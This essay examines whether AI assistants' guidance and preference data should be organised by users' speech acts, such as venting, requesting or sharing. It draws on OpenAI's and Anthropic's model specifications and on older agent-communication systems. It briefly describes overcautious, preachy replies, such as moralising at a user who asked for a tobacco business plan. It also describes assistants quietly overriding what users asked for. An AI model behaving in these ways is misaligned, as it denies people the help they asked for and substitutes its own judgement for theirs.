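*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied the same reasoning to LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and decided whether to open the calendar, ask first or do nothing. Horvitz derived a threshold probability at which acting and not acting are equally good. With the original values in the example, sympathy is the better reply when the probability of venting is above 3/7, about 43%. An "advice" label lowers that probability from 60% to 27% if the label is 80% accurate, but only to 50% if it is 60% accurate, so the less accurate label doesn't change which reply is better.

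A question is likewise useless if every answer would lead to the same reply. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) makes the related point that an answer has no positive information value if it changes neither the assistant's beliefs nor the value of its options. Asking how long the user has worked for the manager might show interest, but the answer is unlikely to settle whether the user wants advice.

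People roughly follow the rule. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) gave 125 participants scenarios such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. Participants were more likely to ask what the customer wanted when they were unsure of the customer's tastes and the list was long. When the list was short, they tended to just recite it. In a second experiment, on requests, participants rated asking as much more likely when there was any uncertainty, but greater uncertainty did not raise the ratings further.

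Covering both purposes in one reply is the counterpart here to reciting a short list. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) describes a model that offers several interpretations with an answer to each. For the message about the report, a sentence of sympathy and an offer of suggestions might be worth 0.7 points to either kind of sender. That would be better than sympathy alone, and better than asking a question if the penalty for asking is more than 0.16 points.

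Assistants can apply the rule well when someone can measure success. The method of Dong and colleagues matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to ask about the details that mattered most for an image. With its help, 76 participants matched reference images more closely and answered fewer questions.

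But these tasks have clear values, such as one point for the right animal and ten for the right diagnosis. It is much harder to put a number on the value of well-timed sympathy, or on the downside of asking an upset person whether they want advice or just want to vent. The question takes a second to read, but it may seem cold. A developer could estimate both numbers by experiment, though they would probably vary between users.

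### When the label adds nothing

The worked example is close to a worst case because all 1,000 people send identical text with no earlier conversation. Real messages vary, and many contain clues to the user's purpose. Someone who adds "What should I say to her tomorrow?" has more or less supplied the label, and a reward model given the whole conversation can learn to score advice higher in such cases.

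A task label can carry the same information as an act label. If people who complain under "workplace conflict" mostly want to vent, and people who complain under "report writing" mostly want advice, the task label might separate the two groups with 80% accuracy. The assistant would then do exactly as well as with the act label in the table.

The source of the label also matters. *A-IPO* (Wang, Ali and colleagues, 2025) includes a proof that extra information about intent can never worsen the best achievable predictions. But a label that a classifier infers from the message alone cannot improve them either, because an ideal reader could infer everything it contains from the same message. Such a label may still help a weaker model, and some training methods infer intent for this reason. A label from the user can settle cases that the text leaves open.

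Pitis and colleagues built pairs of replies for which the better one depended entirely on the context. GPT-4 Turbo chose correctly 50% of the time without the context and 90% of the time with a one-sentence criterion. On real comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between replies, guessing the context from the message and the two replies raised the accuracy of their own reward model only from 77% to 78%. Accuracy reached 91% when the guess also drew on which reply the person had picked, but that figure is inflated because the answer had leaked into the context.

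A user's earlier choices may also help. In one of their tests with invented user profiles, 32 past choices were enough to recover most of the benefit of knowing the profile. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also studies whether a model can infer a new person's preferences from a few examples. Past choices work best for inferring stable tastes, such as a liking for short replies. A user's purpose changes from one message to the next, so someone who has asked for advice all week may now want only to complain.

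## What published model specifications and preference datasets use instead

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long accounts of how their models should treat people. OpenAI groups its rules under principles and ranks them by who may override them, while Anthropic relies more on values and judgement. Neither company sorts its guidance by the user's speech act, although the right reply depends on that act in many of the cases they discuss. The people who build preference datasets mostly sort messages by task or topic.

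### Who can override a rule, and how

OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 gives every rule one of five levels of authority. Nobody in a conversation can override a root rule. Only OpenAI can change a system-level rule, for example to suit the user's age. Developers can replace developer-level defaults, and users can replace user-level defaults by explicitly asking for something else. The lowest level consists of guidelines, which users can override implicitly. For example, if a user asks the model to speak like a realistic pirate, the guideline against swearing no longer applies, even though the user never mentioned swearing.

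The two lowest levels therefore differ in how indirect a request can be. A hint is enough to change the tone of an answer, but a user who wants a less objective answer has to ask for one. OpenAI describes truthfulness and objectivity as "anchors for trust and predictability" that should not drift without an explicit instruction. Speech act theory leaves open how an assistant should respond when a user pastes in a report and asks whether it is any good, while obviously hoping for praise. Under OpenAI's rule, the user has only hinted at wanting praise, so the assistant may put its verdict more gently but should not change it.

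OpenAI tries to turn as many rules as possible into guidelines to avoid being paternalistic. Much of the model's behaviour therefore depends on how well it interprets hints, even though OpenAI never lists the acts a user might be performing.

Some messages contain no instruction. OpenAI mentions users who paste in an error message hoping for an explanation, or code and failed tests hoping for a fix. The assistant should work out what they want. If it can't, it should give an answer that suits several interpretations or make a safe guess, stating its assumptions and asking questions where appropriate. It should also assume that users have much the same goals as an average, reasonable person, and avoid trivial questions.

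That assumption works well for error messages, since nearly everyone who pastes one in wants it fixed or explained. It is less helpful for the message about the rewritten report, which reasonable people might send for several reasons. One passage in the Model Spec comes close to this case. OpenAI lets the assistant suggest ways to handle trouble with a peer, but forbids it to contact the peer on its own initiative. OpenAI's concern there is unauthorised action, and it does not discuss whether the user wanted advice.

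### Examples that turn on the act

The examples in OpenAI's October 2025 model specification often make distinctions that its headings do not. In each of these cases, the assistant can go wrong by responding to a speech act that the user did not perform.

| What the user writes | Where OpenAI puts the case | What the user is doing | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error message and nothing else | Chain of command | Probably requesting an explanation | Explain it, stating any assumptions |
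| They are curious about a paid plan, but money is tight | Chain of command | Indirectly asking for advice | Compare the plans without pushing the paid one |
| "Help me write a business plan to start a tobacco company" | Chain of command | Requesting a plan | Write the plan without asking for an ethical justification |
| A haiku, with a request for an opinion | Truth-seeking | Seeking evaluation | Give an honest opinion |
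| Their dog died yesterday | Style | Sharing bad news | Offer sympathy and a willingness to listen |

In the tobacco example, the user asks for a plan, but the reply that OpenAI rejects opens with ethical questions, as if the user had asked whether the business was a good idea. The rejected reply about the dog has a similar problem, because it adds suggestions the user didn't request.

Two of OpenAI's rules on sycophancy also concern users who ask for an evaluation. When a user states their view while asking for the assistant's, the assistant may acknowledge or sympathise with the user's view but should not change its answer to match. When a user asks for a critique, the assistant should offer constructive criticism and not just praise.

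The style section has a lighter example of sharing, in which a user mentions getting very drunk the night before. OpenAI approves of a brief, friendly reply that asks about a hangover and rejects a longer one that offers remedies. So OpenAI had already decided that sharing calls for a different kind of reply from requesting, although it showed this through examples without naming the category.

A reader who wants to know when the assistant should hold back advice has to piece the answer together from several sections. This is the best argument for an index by speech act, which could be added without rewriting the rules.

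Such an index could not stand alone, because an act label would not help in other examples, where the reply depends on who set up the assistant or who might be listening. An assistant in a recipe app declines to give the sports news, an ordinary request, because the developer set it up to talk about food. A maths tutor keeps giving hints when a pupil tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. When someone asks whether the tooth fairy is real, OpenAI prefers an evasive answer, since a parent may be listening with a child.

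Distress is a more serious exception. OpenAI covers signs of suicidal feelings, delusion or mania in its safety rules, separately from its advice on warmth. A rule to acknowledge venting and hold back advice could be dangerous for someone who is describing a plan to harm themselves. An index by speech act would therefore need an exception at the top of the entry for venting that gives the risk priority over the act.

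### The revision of October 2026

OpenAI replaced most of this structure on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, compares the old and new headings. The old ones included the chain of command, staying in bounds, seeking the truth, doing the best work and using an appropriate style. The new ones are the five values: being faithful to human intent, minimising harm, being honest and transparent, facilitating human agency and acting with care. The chain of command remains under faithfulness to human intent.

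OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style guidance, including the section that held the examples of the dog and the drunken night. It now deliberately leaves many details of style and personality to users' preferences. This makes sense for things like formatting, but is less obviously right for bereavement, where the choice between sympathy and suggestions is more than a matter of style. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), which regrets the loss of whole sections on loving humanity and being curious. He thinks OpenAI was wrong to treat them as style.

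The new text is more explicit about speech acts than the old one in a few places. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI now tells the model not to turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture. That rule names the user's act and a reply that does not fit it, much like an entry in an index of speech acts. If a user wants to learn a skill but also asks the model to do the work for them, the model should briefly explain the conflict and let the user choose.

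The revision also contains a new section on using context, such as memories of earlier conversations. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German summary, lists several of its rules:

- The model should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred.
- It should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says so.
- A preference inferred from context never overrides an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level.
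- When something is unclear or sensitive, or an action is costly, the model should reveal its assumption or ask.

These rules would also be sensible for act labels. If an assistant infers that a user is venting in one message, it should not store that as a fact about the user, and it should drop the label as soon as the user asks for advice.

### What the user meant and what the user would want

In the new text, OpenAI criticises models that follow instructions only literally or aim for immediate approval. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it also criticises a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because such a model replaces the user's judgement with its own. OpenAI's example is an angry email. The model can point out that the user might regret sending it, but should not treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already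 made.

This limits how far an assistant can go in reading indirect acts. A model that answers an indirect request is doing what the user asked. Predicting that a user would welcome advice, even correctly, is different from being asked for it. If the assistant thinks the user who sent the message about the report would benefit from a plan, it can offer one but should leave the choice to the user.

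The same reasoning applies to withholding advice. If a hidden classifier labels a message as venting, and the assistant therefore doesn't mention that employees often have only a short time to file a formal complaint, it has privately decided that the user wants only sympathy. OpenAI's new section on context partly remedies this. Under that section, KIberblick notes, the model should fully and correctly answer questions about how it used context, so a user who asks "Why didn't you tell me that?" should learn that the assistant took the message as venting. But users can only ask about omissions they have noticed, so the assistant should briefly mention anything important, whatever the label.

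OpenAI is strictest about opinions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users and developers can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but that the model should not infer such a request from what it thinks they want to hear. For example, someone who describes a quarrel with a manager usually hopes to hear that the manager was wrong, but under this rule that hope does not count as a request for the assistant to take sides.

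One example in the new text shows a conflict that no act label would resolve. A user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI rejects both ordering it straight away and flatly refusing. The model should ask whether this is an intended exception or whether the user would like to wait before deciding. Both messages are plainly requests, and the model has to decide how much weight to give the older one.

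Mowshowitz finds many of the new examples less useful because their answers are "overdetermined", meaning that several considerations lead to the same reply. Such an example does not teach the model or the reader what to do in a hard case. KIberblick describes a case that seems open to this objection, in which an AI agent that automatically pays bills notices that a supplier's bank details have changed and asks before paying. The risk of fraud, the cost and the difficulty of getting the money back would each justify the question, so a reader can't tell which one OpenAI considers decisive. The lava cake example is more useful because the user's two requests call for opposite actions.

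Writers could avoid overdetermined examples by keeping the subject fixed and changing only the speech act. The message about the report could appear four times, once on its own and once each followed by "I just needed to tell someone", "What should I say to her tomorrow?" and "Was she right?" If the four replies differed, a reader would know that the speech act had made the difference. OpenAI already aims for examples near "an important decision boundary", and sets like this would be one way to produce them.

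### Claude's constitution

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to consider a person's immediate desires, final goals and "background desiderata", which are standards that a reply should meet but that people rarely state.

An immediate desire is what the person wants from this exchange, and Claude should interpret it neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so offering only one would be too literal. Someone who asks Claude to improve the flow of an essay probably does not want the content changed. The final goal is the reason behind the request. A programmer who asks for help with one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices. An unstated standard might be that Claude should keep to the programming language the code already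 uses.

These examples all involve requests, but the distinction also helps with venting. The writer of the message about the report may want sympathy now, which is an immediate desire, and may also want the rewriting to stop, which is a final goal. An assistant could therefore acknowledge the frustration first and offer help afterwards. An act label is mainly a guess about the immediate desire, so it is narrower than Anthropic's scheme. It also makes a distinction that Anthropic's scheme leaves to Claude, because the definition of an immediate desire doesn't include a way to recognise that someone wants sympathy.

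Anthropic also suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a message, then choosing the reply that would work best as a policy for all of them, mainly when a request could be harmful. The earlier calculation did the same for an ordinary message, a complaint sent by 1,000 people, and found that even the best single policy fails many of them.

### What preference datasets record

Developers have labelled prompts by use for years. The best-known early case is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) sorted customers' prompts to OpenAI's models into ten categories. About 46% asked the model to generate text, 12% were open questions, 11% brainstorming and 8% chat. The smaller categories included rewriting, summarising and classifying.

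Most of these are kinds of request, so the labels distinguish one directive from another. Messages that vent or share something would probably have been labelled "chat". The researchers asked labellers to infer what each user intended, but the category recorded only the use case. They also told labellers to skip prompts whose task was very unclear. That is reasonable for training a model to follow instructions, but it tends to remove the messages for which an act label would be most useful.

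Later datasets use different categories but come little closer to recording speech acts. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), NVIDIA's set of more than 40,000 human comparisons, covers general questions, science and technology, code, and languages other than English. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of reward models, has sections on factual accuracy, following precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. A reward model could score well on it while preferring a list of tips for every user who complains about a manager, since no section tests for that preference.

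PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, offers a better precedent. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to language models and rate the replies. The participants chose whether each conversation would be unguided, about their values or about a controversial subject. These labels are closer to topics than to acts, but they come from the people who wrote the messages rather than from annotators guessing later. The same method could record acts with little extra work, by asking people before they type whether they want advice, an opinion or just someone to listen.

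None of these four sources labels messages as venting, sharing or seeking evaluation. OpenAI has a classifier that sorts ChatGPT messages partly by purpose, but built it to study how people use the product. Researchers can't yet use these datasets to check whether act labels predict preferences better than task labels do. They would first have to add the act labels, and they couldn't ask the original users what they meant.

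### A specification built on speech acts

The nearest published attempt to specify an AI system's behaviour with speech act theory concerns the system's own utterances. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, treat the system's behaviour as an illocutionary act and the harm as its perlocutionary effect. They make this distinction because fairness researchers use "harm" sometimes for what a system does and sometimes for what happens as a result, which often makes it unclear what a test for harm measures.

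They define three kinds of harmful act, all of which help entrench a harmful social hierarchy, such as one based on race or sexuality.

- In stereotyping, the system portrays members of a group as alike and different from others, and treats the shared trait as a mark of truly belonging to the group. One of the examples is a claim that gay men are not very masculine.
- In demeaning, the system disempowers a group by portraying it as different, without treating the trait as a mark of belonging. Calling bisexual people "messed up" is an example.
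- In erasure, the system ignores differences that matter socially, as when it denies that bisexuality exists.

These definitions are precise enough for people to argue over particular cases, and a developer can test for an act without first measuring its effects on society. But Searle's five classes of speech act contribute little to them. Corvi and colleagues say that stereotyping acts are usually assertives, that demeaning acts can belong to four of the classes, and that erasing acts can belong to any of the five. The three kinds differ in how the system portrays similarity, difference and belonging, concepts the researchers took from linguistic anthropology.

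The researchers' distinction between act and effect is also not entirely clear. They hold that a hierarchy becomes more entrenched at the moment the system produces the text, and they count this as a perlocutionary effect. But for Austin, such effects normally occur in an audience, and nobody may have read the text yet. The researchers also include changes in readers' beliefs or feelings, which fit the theory better.

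Someone writing rules for conversation could still borrow the method of taking a vague complaint about an assistant and defining the act behind it. "The assistant is preachy" might become "the assistant gives a moral judgement when the user asked only for information or help". A tester can check for that in the tobacco example without asking whether anyone felt judged. Unlike the harms in the taxonomy, preachiness depends on what the user asked for, so the definition has to mention the user's act too.

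### Principles, judgement and tables of categories

Both companies have reasons not to build their documents around a table of categories. One is that detailed rules go out of date. OpenAI used to tell its models to show their working before answering difficult calculations, but no longer needs to because the models now learn this in training. A model that can already tell venting from a request may not need a table that explains the difference. OpenAI also wants its models to exercise judgement in situations their instructions do not address, and a table of four acts would leave many situations unaddressed.

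Anthropic is more worried about what a model learns from following a rule when the rule doesn't fit the case. Its constitution gives the example of training Claude always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional subjects, even when this does not serve the person. Claude might conclude that it is the sort of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. That rule depends on the topic. Basing it on the speech act would improve it, since someone who mentions a sad film would no longer get a referral. But a rule based on speech acts, such as "always hold back advice when the user is venting", could go wrong in the same way. A model that followed it with someone about to miss a deadline might learn that sounding supportive matters more than being useful.

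OpenAI argues that intelligence alone cannot tell a model which trade-offs to make. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people would have nothing specific to debate, and the model would make the decisions. "Act with care" has some of the same weakness. Two employees could both support it but disagree about whether to advise a user who complains about a manager, and those words wouldn't settle who was right. A written entry on venting would make the disagreement explicit. OpenAI compares its document to a constitution supplemented by case law. In that comparison, act labels belong with the case law, because they help people find and compare decisions made under broader principles.

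They may be most useful in testing. In OpenAI's tests, compliance with its Model Spec rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI reports the results by section of the document. *SpecEval* (2025) similarly tests 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements about behaviour from published specifications. In one of its examples, GPT-4.1 breaks a rule about being "rationally optimistic" by making unrealistic guarantees.

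Suppose a model regularly gives unwanted advice to people who are only sharing news. Some of those failures would count against warmth, some against brevity and some against respect for the user's choices, and each score might fall by only a point or two. If testers also tagged each test message with the user's speech act, they could add up the failures for sharing and see the problem. This would not require a classifier in the finished product, and the labels could be accurate because the people who write the test messages can decide which act each one performs.

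## Earlier software that was specified by speech acts

Some software designers in the 1980s and 1990s organised whole systems by speech act. They designed languages in which programs sent each other requests and statements, and an office messaging system, The Coordinator, in which employees labelled their own messages by speech act. In both, the sender declared the act, so the software did not have to infer it.

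### Messages between programs

KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, let programs by different developers exchange information. It came out of a project backed by ARPA, the US defence research agency. Each message starts with a performative, a word that names the act the message performs. *KQML as an Agent Communication Language* (Finin, Fritzson and colleagues, 1994) gives the example of a program that requests the price of an IBM share.

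| Part of the message | Value | What it tells the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Performative | ask-one | The sender wants a single answer |
| Content | (PRICE IBM ?price) | The question itself |
| Receiver | stock-server | Which program should answer |
| Language | LPROLOG | How to read the content |
| Ontology | NYSE-TICKS | Which vocabulary the content uses |

The same question gets a different kind of reply depending on the performative. With "ask-all" the server returns every answer as one set, with "stream-all" it sends them separately, and with "subscribe" it keeps sending new ones. Ideally, an index of speech acts for an assistant would work the same way, with the act determining the form of the reply and the topic its content.

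KQML software ignores the content of a message except to find where it begins and ends, so it can handle the speech act without interpreting the content. Each message has a topic label as well as an act label. The topic label, called the ontology field, lets other programs route the message by subject.

Developers could add their own performatives to KQML, but according to *The KQML Language*, anyone who used a reserved performative had to implement it in the standard way. That rule requires an exact account of what each performative means. Labrou and Finin later gave one in *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language*, defining KQML's performatives in terms of programs' "cognitive" states. The best-known account of this kind is for a rival language, FIPA-ACL.

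### What FIPA required of a sender

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) was a non-profit standards body whose members were mostly companies and universities. FIPA (2002) defines 22 speech acts and builds them from four basic ones: inform, request, confirm and disconfirm. Each act has preconditions, which must hold before a program performs it, and a rational effect, which is the outcome a program performs it to achieve.

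When program i informs program j that φ is true, the definition is:

- Preconditions: B_i φ ∧ ¬B_i (Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)
- Rational effect: B_j φ

B_i φ means that i believes φ. Bif_j φ means that j believes either φ or its negation, and Uif_j φ means that j is unsure but leans one way. The sender must therefore believe φ and must not believe that the receiver already has a view on it, but it doesn't have to find out what the receiver thinks. If the sender believes that the receiver is leaning towards φ, it should confirm φ instead. If it believes that the receiver is wrong about something, such as thinking that sharks are mammals, it should disconfirm the mistaken claim.

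When i requests that j perform an action a, the definition is:

- Preconditions: FP(a)[i\j] ∧ B_i Agent(j, a) ∧ ¬B_i I_j Done(a)
- Rational effect: Done(a)

The sender must believe that j is the one who would perform the action, and must not believe that j already intends to. The first term adds any preconditions of the action itself that concern the sender's state of mind. Most of these conditions resemble Searle's felicity conditions for requesting.

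One of FIPA's examples uses both acts. One program, here called Asker, has to find out whether the town of Lannion is in Normandy, and another, here called Atlas, has geographical data.

1. Asker requests that Atlas inform it whether Lannion is in Normandy. Asker believes that this is something Atlas would do, and does not believe that Atlas already intends to do it.
2. Atlas believes that Lannion is not in Normandy. It does not believe that Asker has a view on the matter, so it meets the preconditions for informing.
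3. Atlas informs Asker that Lannion is not in Normandy. The rational effect is that Asker believes this.
4. Asker is now entitled to believe that Atlas thinks so and wants Asker to think so too. Whether Asker adopts the belief depends on how far it trusts Atlas.

If Atlas had no information about Lannion, it would send a refusal with the reason. Asker can't assume it will get a reply, because Atlas is independent and may be busy.

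The only act that FIPA requires every program to support is "not-understood", which a program uses to tell a sender that it did not act on a message, and why. Assistants usually lack an equivalent. If an assistant mistakes a complaint for a request for advice, it gives advice, and the user has to work out what went wrong.

### Beliefs that nobody can check

FIPA's definitions are precise but hard to enforce. A program's goals and intentions may exist only as implicit assumptions in its code, and FIPA acknowledges that it had not solved how to test whether a program conforms. Developers could also use the message labels without following their definitions. The *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide* notes that JADE, a platform for building such programs, did not explicitly take the language's semantics into account. The add-on could catch an "inform" message that contained an action instead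 of a statement, but a false statement would have passed that check.

Singh (1999), in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, objects to defining speech acts by beliefs and intentions at all. Outsiders can't verify a program's beliefs without seeing its internal workings, and Singh argues that even knowing them fully would not settle what it believes. This matters most in online commerce, where programs belong to different owners with different interests. A seller's program could mislead every buyer, and nobody could show that it had broken the rules for the act of informing.

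Singh instead defines speech acts by the public commitments they create. For example, raising a hand at an auction counts as a bid whatever the person intended, and clicking "submit" on a shopping site authorises a charge to the buyer's card.

| Act | Defined by beliefs (FIPA) | Defined by commitments (Singh) |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | The sender believes the statement and does not think the receiver has a view on it | The sender answers to the receiver for the statement's truth |
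| Requesting | The sender thinks the receiver would be the one to act and does not think it already intends to | The sender answers to the wider group for its claim that the receiver will take on such a request |
| Agreeing or promising | The sender tells the receiver that it intends to act | The sender answers to the receiver for the action's getting done |

The last row shows the difference best. Under FIPA's formula, a program that agrees to deliver a box has only reported an intention. If it drops that intention an hour later, the report was still true when sent. Under Singh's definition, the program has broken a commitment, and anyone can tell if they have a record of the messages and know the box never arrived.

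Singh still gives sincerity a role. Following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, he holds that a speaker who informs someone of something also commits to believing it and to having good grounds for it. But he concedes that outsiders can't reliably check whether the speaker believes it, so that commitment is of little use between strangers' programs.

Commitments are a good model for rules about an assistant's replies. For example, a specification could treat praise as a commitment to point to the passages that deserve it, and a tester could check whether the assistant does so.

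Commitments are a poorer model for what users do. Someone who complains about a manager has committed to very little, and the assistant needs to know what they want, which is as private as any belief. Neither FIPA nor Singh defines venting. FIPA's 22 acts include no complaints, thanks or apologies, and Singh lists expressives as a category but does not say what commitments they create.

The standard definitions were also too general. Chopra and Singh (2012), in *Agent Communication*, conclude that they were rarely adequate for real applications, and that developers added further meanings without documenting them. Chopra and Singh recommend defining acts separately for each application. A specification with a single entry for "requesting" could have the same problem if raters or engineers privately decided that requests for code and for comfort needed different treatment.

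### The Coordinator

The Coordinator, a program for IBM-compatible PCs, applied similar ideas to messages between office workers. It grew out of work by Fernando Flores and the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who together wrote *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986). *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work* (Winograd, 1987) describes how an employee started a message by choosing an act such as "Request" or "Offer" from a menu. After "Request", the program displayed "What is your request?" and prompted for the dates by which the recipient should answer and finish. It did not try to interpret the text. Winograd points out that "Noon?" is a clear request between two people who often have lunch together.

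A request opened what Winograd and Flores called a conversation for action. Suppose a manager requests a report from an employee.

| Where the conversation stands | Moves that continue it | Moves that end it |
|---|---|---|
| The manager has made the request | The employee promises the report or makes a counter-offer | The employee declines, or the manager cancels |
| The employee has made a counter-offer | The manager accepts it or makes another | The manager cancels |
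| The employee has promised the report | The employee says that it is finished | Either of them backs out |
| The employee has said that it is finished | The manager says that it is not satisfactory, and the employee's promise stands again | The manager declares that it is satisfactory |

The menus changed as the conversation progressed. Once the employee had promised the report, "Cancel" replaced "Decline". Because each message carried a label for the act it performed, the program could also list the promises a person had yet to keep, or the requests that colleagues had yet to answer. Like KQML, The Coordinator combined these act labels with a topic label, a keyword that grouped related conversations.

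An assistant that answers at once does not need to promise an answer, but a final verdict like the manager's would help its developer, because a user who stops typing may be satisfied or may have given up. The Coordinator did not fully solve this problem either, since Winograd notes that people may take silence for acceptance after a while.

Users could send a "free-form" message for anything that was not a move in the conversation. An employee who wanted to complain that the manager had rewritten the report would probably have sent one.

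*Computer Systems and the Design of Organizational Interaction* (Flores, Graves and colleagues, 1988) acknowledges the system's side effects. Because every message either was or wasn't a request, it became hard to make a tentative suggestion just to see how a colleague would react. New users could find labelled requests unfriendly. Even "free-form" acquired a meaning, because recipients knew the sender could have chosen "Request" and might conclude that the sender wasn't asking for anything. The designers found that the system worked best where people felt secure in their jobs and knew which requests they could safely refuse.

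Independent evidence is thin. In *Do Categories Have Politics?*, Suchman (1993) cites field studies by Johnson and colleagues in 1986 and by Bullen and Bennett in 1990 as showing that people chose which features to use and ignored the rest. She gives no figures, and notes that such selective use could reflect badly on the design or the users, or could show that people like software they can adapt. The reports of success come mainly from the designers. In *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, Winograd (1994) writes that The Coordinator and its successors worked much better for managing engineering changes at a large manufacturer than among researchers at a telecommunications laboratory. In his experience, people welcome explicit structure in work that already has some and resent it in work that has little.

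If that holds for assistants, users would accept labels most readily for routine requests, where the assistant seldom needs them. They would accept them less readily in very unstructured conversation, such as complaining about a manager.

### Suchman and Winograd on categories

Lucy Suchman, a researcher at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory, argued that a system like The Coordinator brings "an agenda of discipline and control" over the people who use it. She starts from the conversation analysts' objection that outsiders find it hard to assign an utterance to a category. The Coordinator avoided this difficulty by making employees categorise their own messages, on the assumption that explicit intentions are better than vague ones. This also left a record that others could later use to hold the employees to account.

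Suchman asks who gets to choose the categories. She draws on the sociologist Harvey Sacks, who described how young people whom adults called "teenagers" came up with "hotrodder", a category they could define and police themselves. By contrast, The Coordinator's users had to describe their actions in terms someone else had chosen. She also sees a tension between the designers' promise to bring order to confused organisations and their report that the software worked best where authority was already settled. This suggested to her that the software mainly reproduced the existing order.

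Winograd replied with a story about his grandfather, who ran a small business out of his pocket, paying for stock from it and putting his customers' money back in. That stopped working as the business grew, because other people, including the tax authorities, needed to know where the money had gone. Standard bookkeeping restricts what people can write down, but it lets strangers work together. Winograd thought explicit requests and promises did the same for large organisations. He denied that his categories were meant as a complete account of human conversation.

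He nevertheless accepted much of the criticism. He agreed that explicit categories suit some settings better than others, that their users must help design them, and that it is dangerous to believe the categories capture everything that matters. In her response, *Speech Acts and Voices*, Suchman (1995) stood by the premise that people who design such systems are also designing life in the organisations that use them.

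For assistants, Winograd and Suchman each seem right about a different group of people. Developers, raters and testers are much like the members of Winograd's large organisation. They are mostly strangers to one another, and their records will be inconsistent if each has a private idea of what counts as venting. Shared categories help them in the way that bookkeeping does. A person talking to an assistant about a bad day has no records to keep consistent with anyone else's, so Winograd's argument gives no reason to make them categorise what they say. Suchman's question about who chooses the categories also applies. People might say that they "just need to talk" but object to a button marked "venting", because the word makes a complaint sound unreasonable.

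### Letting users pick the act

An assistant could still offer users the option of labelling their messages by speech act. The nearest precedent is The Coordinator, whose labels could seem cold to the colleagues who read them. An assistant will not be offended, so labelling would avoid that drawback. It would also bring fewer benefits, because The Coordinator gave its users reminders and lists, while an assistant's user would get only a better reply.

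The earlier example of 1,000 identical complaints shows which buttons would be worth having. In it, 600 people are venting and 400 want advice, and 90% of the first group and 20% of the second prefer sympathy. Suppose that people press a button only when its label is true of them, and that the assistant sends everyone else the reply most of them would prefer.

| Button | Who presses it | Senders who get the reply they prefer |
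|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 62% |
| "I'd like advice" | 30% of those who want advice | 69% |
| "Just listen" | 30% of those who are venting | 62% |
| "Just listen" | 70% of those who are venting | 72% |

The assistant sends sympathy by default, so the advice button helps even if few people use it, while the "Just listen" button changes nothing at first.

The button starts to matter once more than half of the people venting press it. Most of the remaining messages then call for advice, so the assistant sends advice to everyone who hasn't pressed it. When 70% of the people venting press the button, this helps the people who want advice but hurts the 180 who are venting and didn't press it. Only 18 of those 180 get the reply they prefer, compared with 162 before. As in the "free-form" problem, the absence of a label has become informative. A developer should therefore start with a button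 for the purpose that the default reply serves worst, and be careful about what the assistant infers when someone doesn't press a button.

With a button at the start, people also have to decide what they want before they have said anything, and some won't know. Flores and colleagues thought it useful for office workers to ask themselves whether they were making a request, but someone who is upset may find it tiresome. An alternative, suggested by the Coordinator's changing menus, is to offer the choice after the first reply. The assistant could answer the message about the report with a sentence of sympathy, followed by two buttons, "Help me talk to her" and "Was she right?" A user who only wanted to complain could ignore both and keep typing.

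## How dialogue acts are annotated and how well annotators agree

When users don't label their own messages, someone else has to work out what act each message performs. Linguists and computer scientists have labelled recorded conversations in this way since the 1990s, using categories called dialogue acts, which are practical versions of speech acts. They usually have several people label the same stretch of talk and then measure how closely the labels match. Most of these researchers did not have chatbots in mind, but their results show how reliably people can label acts and where they go wrong.

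### What the main schemes record

The Map Task scheme comes from the Human Communication Research Centre (HCRC) in Edinburgh. In the Map Task, two people have slightly different versions of a map, and one describes a route for the other to draw. In *The Reliability of a Dialogue Structure Coding Scheme*, Carletta, Isard and colleagues divide the talk into moves and give each move one of twelve labels. A coder first decides whether a move starts an exchange, responds to something or prepares for a new exchange. If it starts one, the coder decides whether it is a command, a statement or one of four kinds of question. Indirect commands count as commands, so a speaker who announces that the route will start above the telephone kiosk is giving an instruction, because they want their partner to find that spot.

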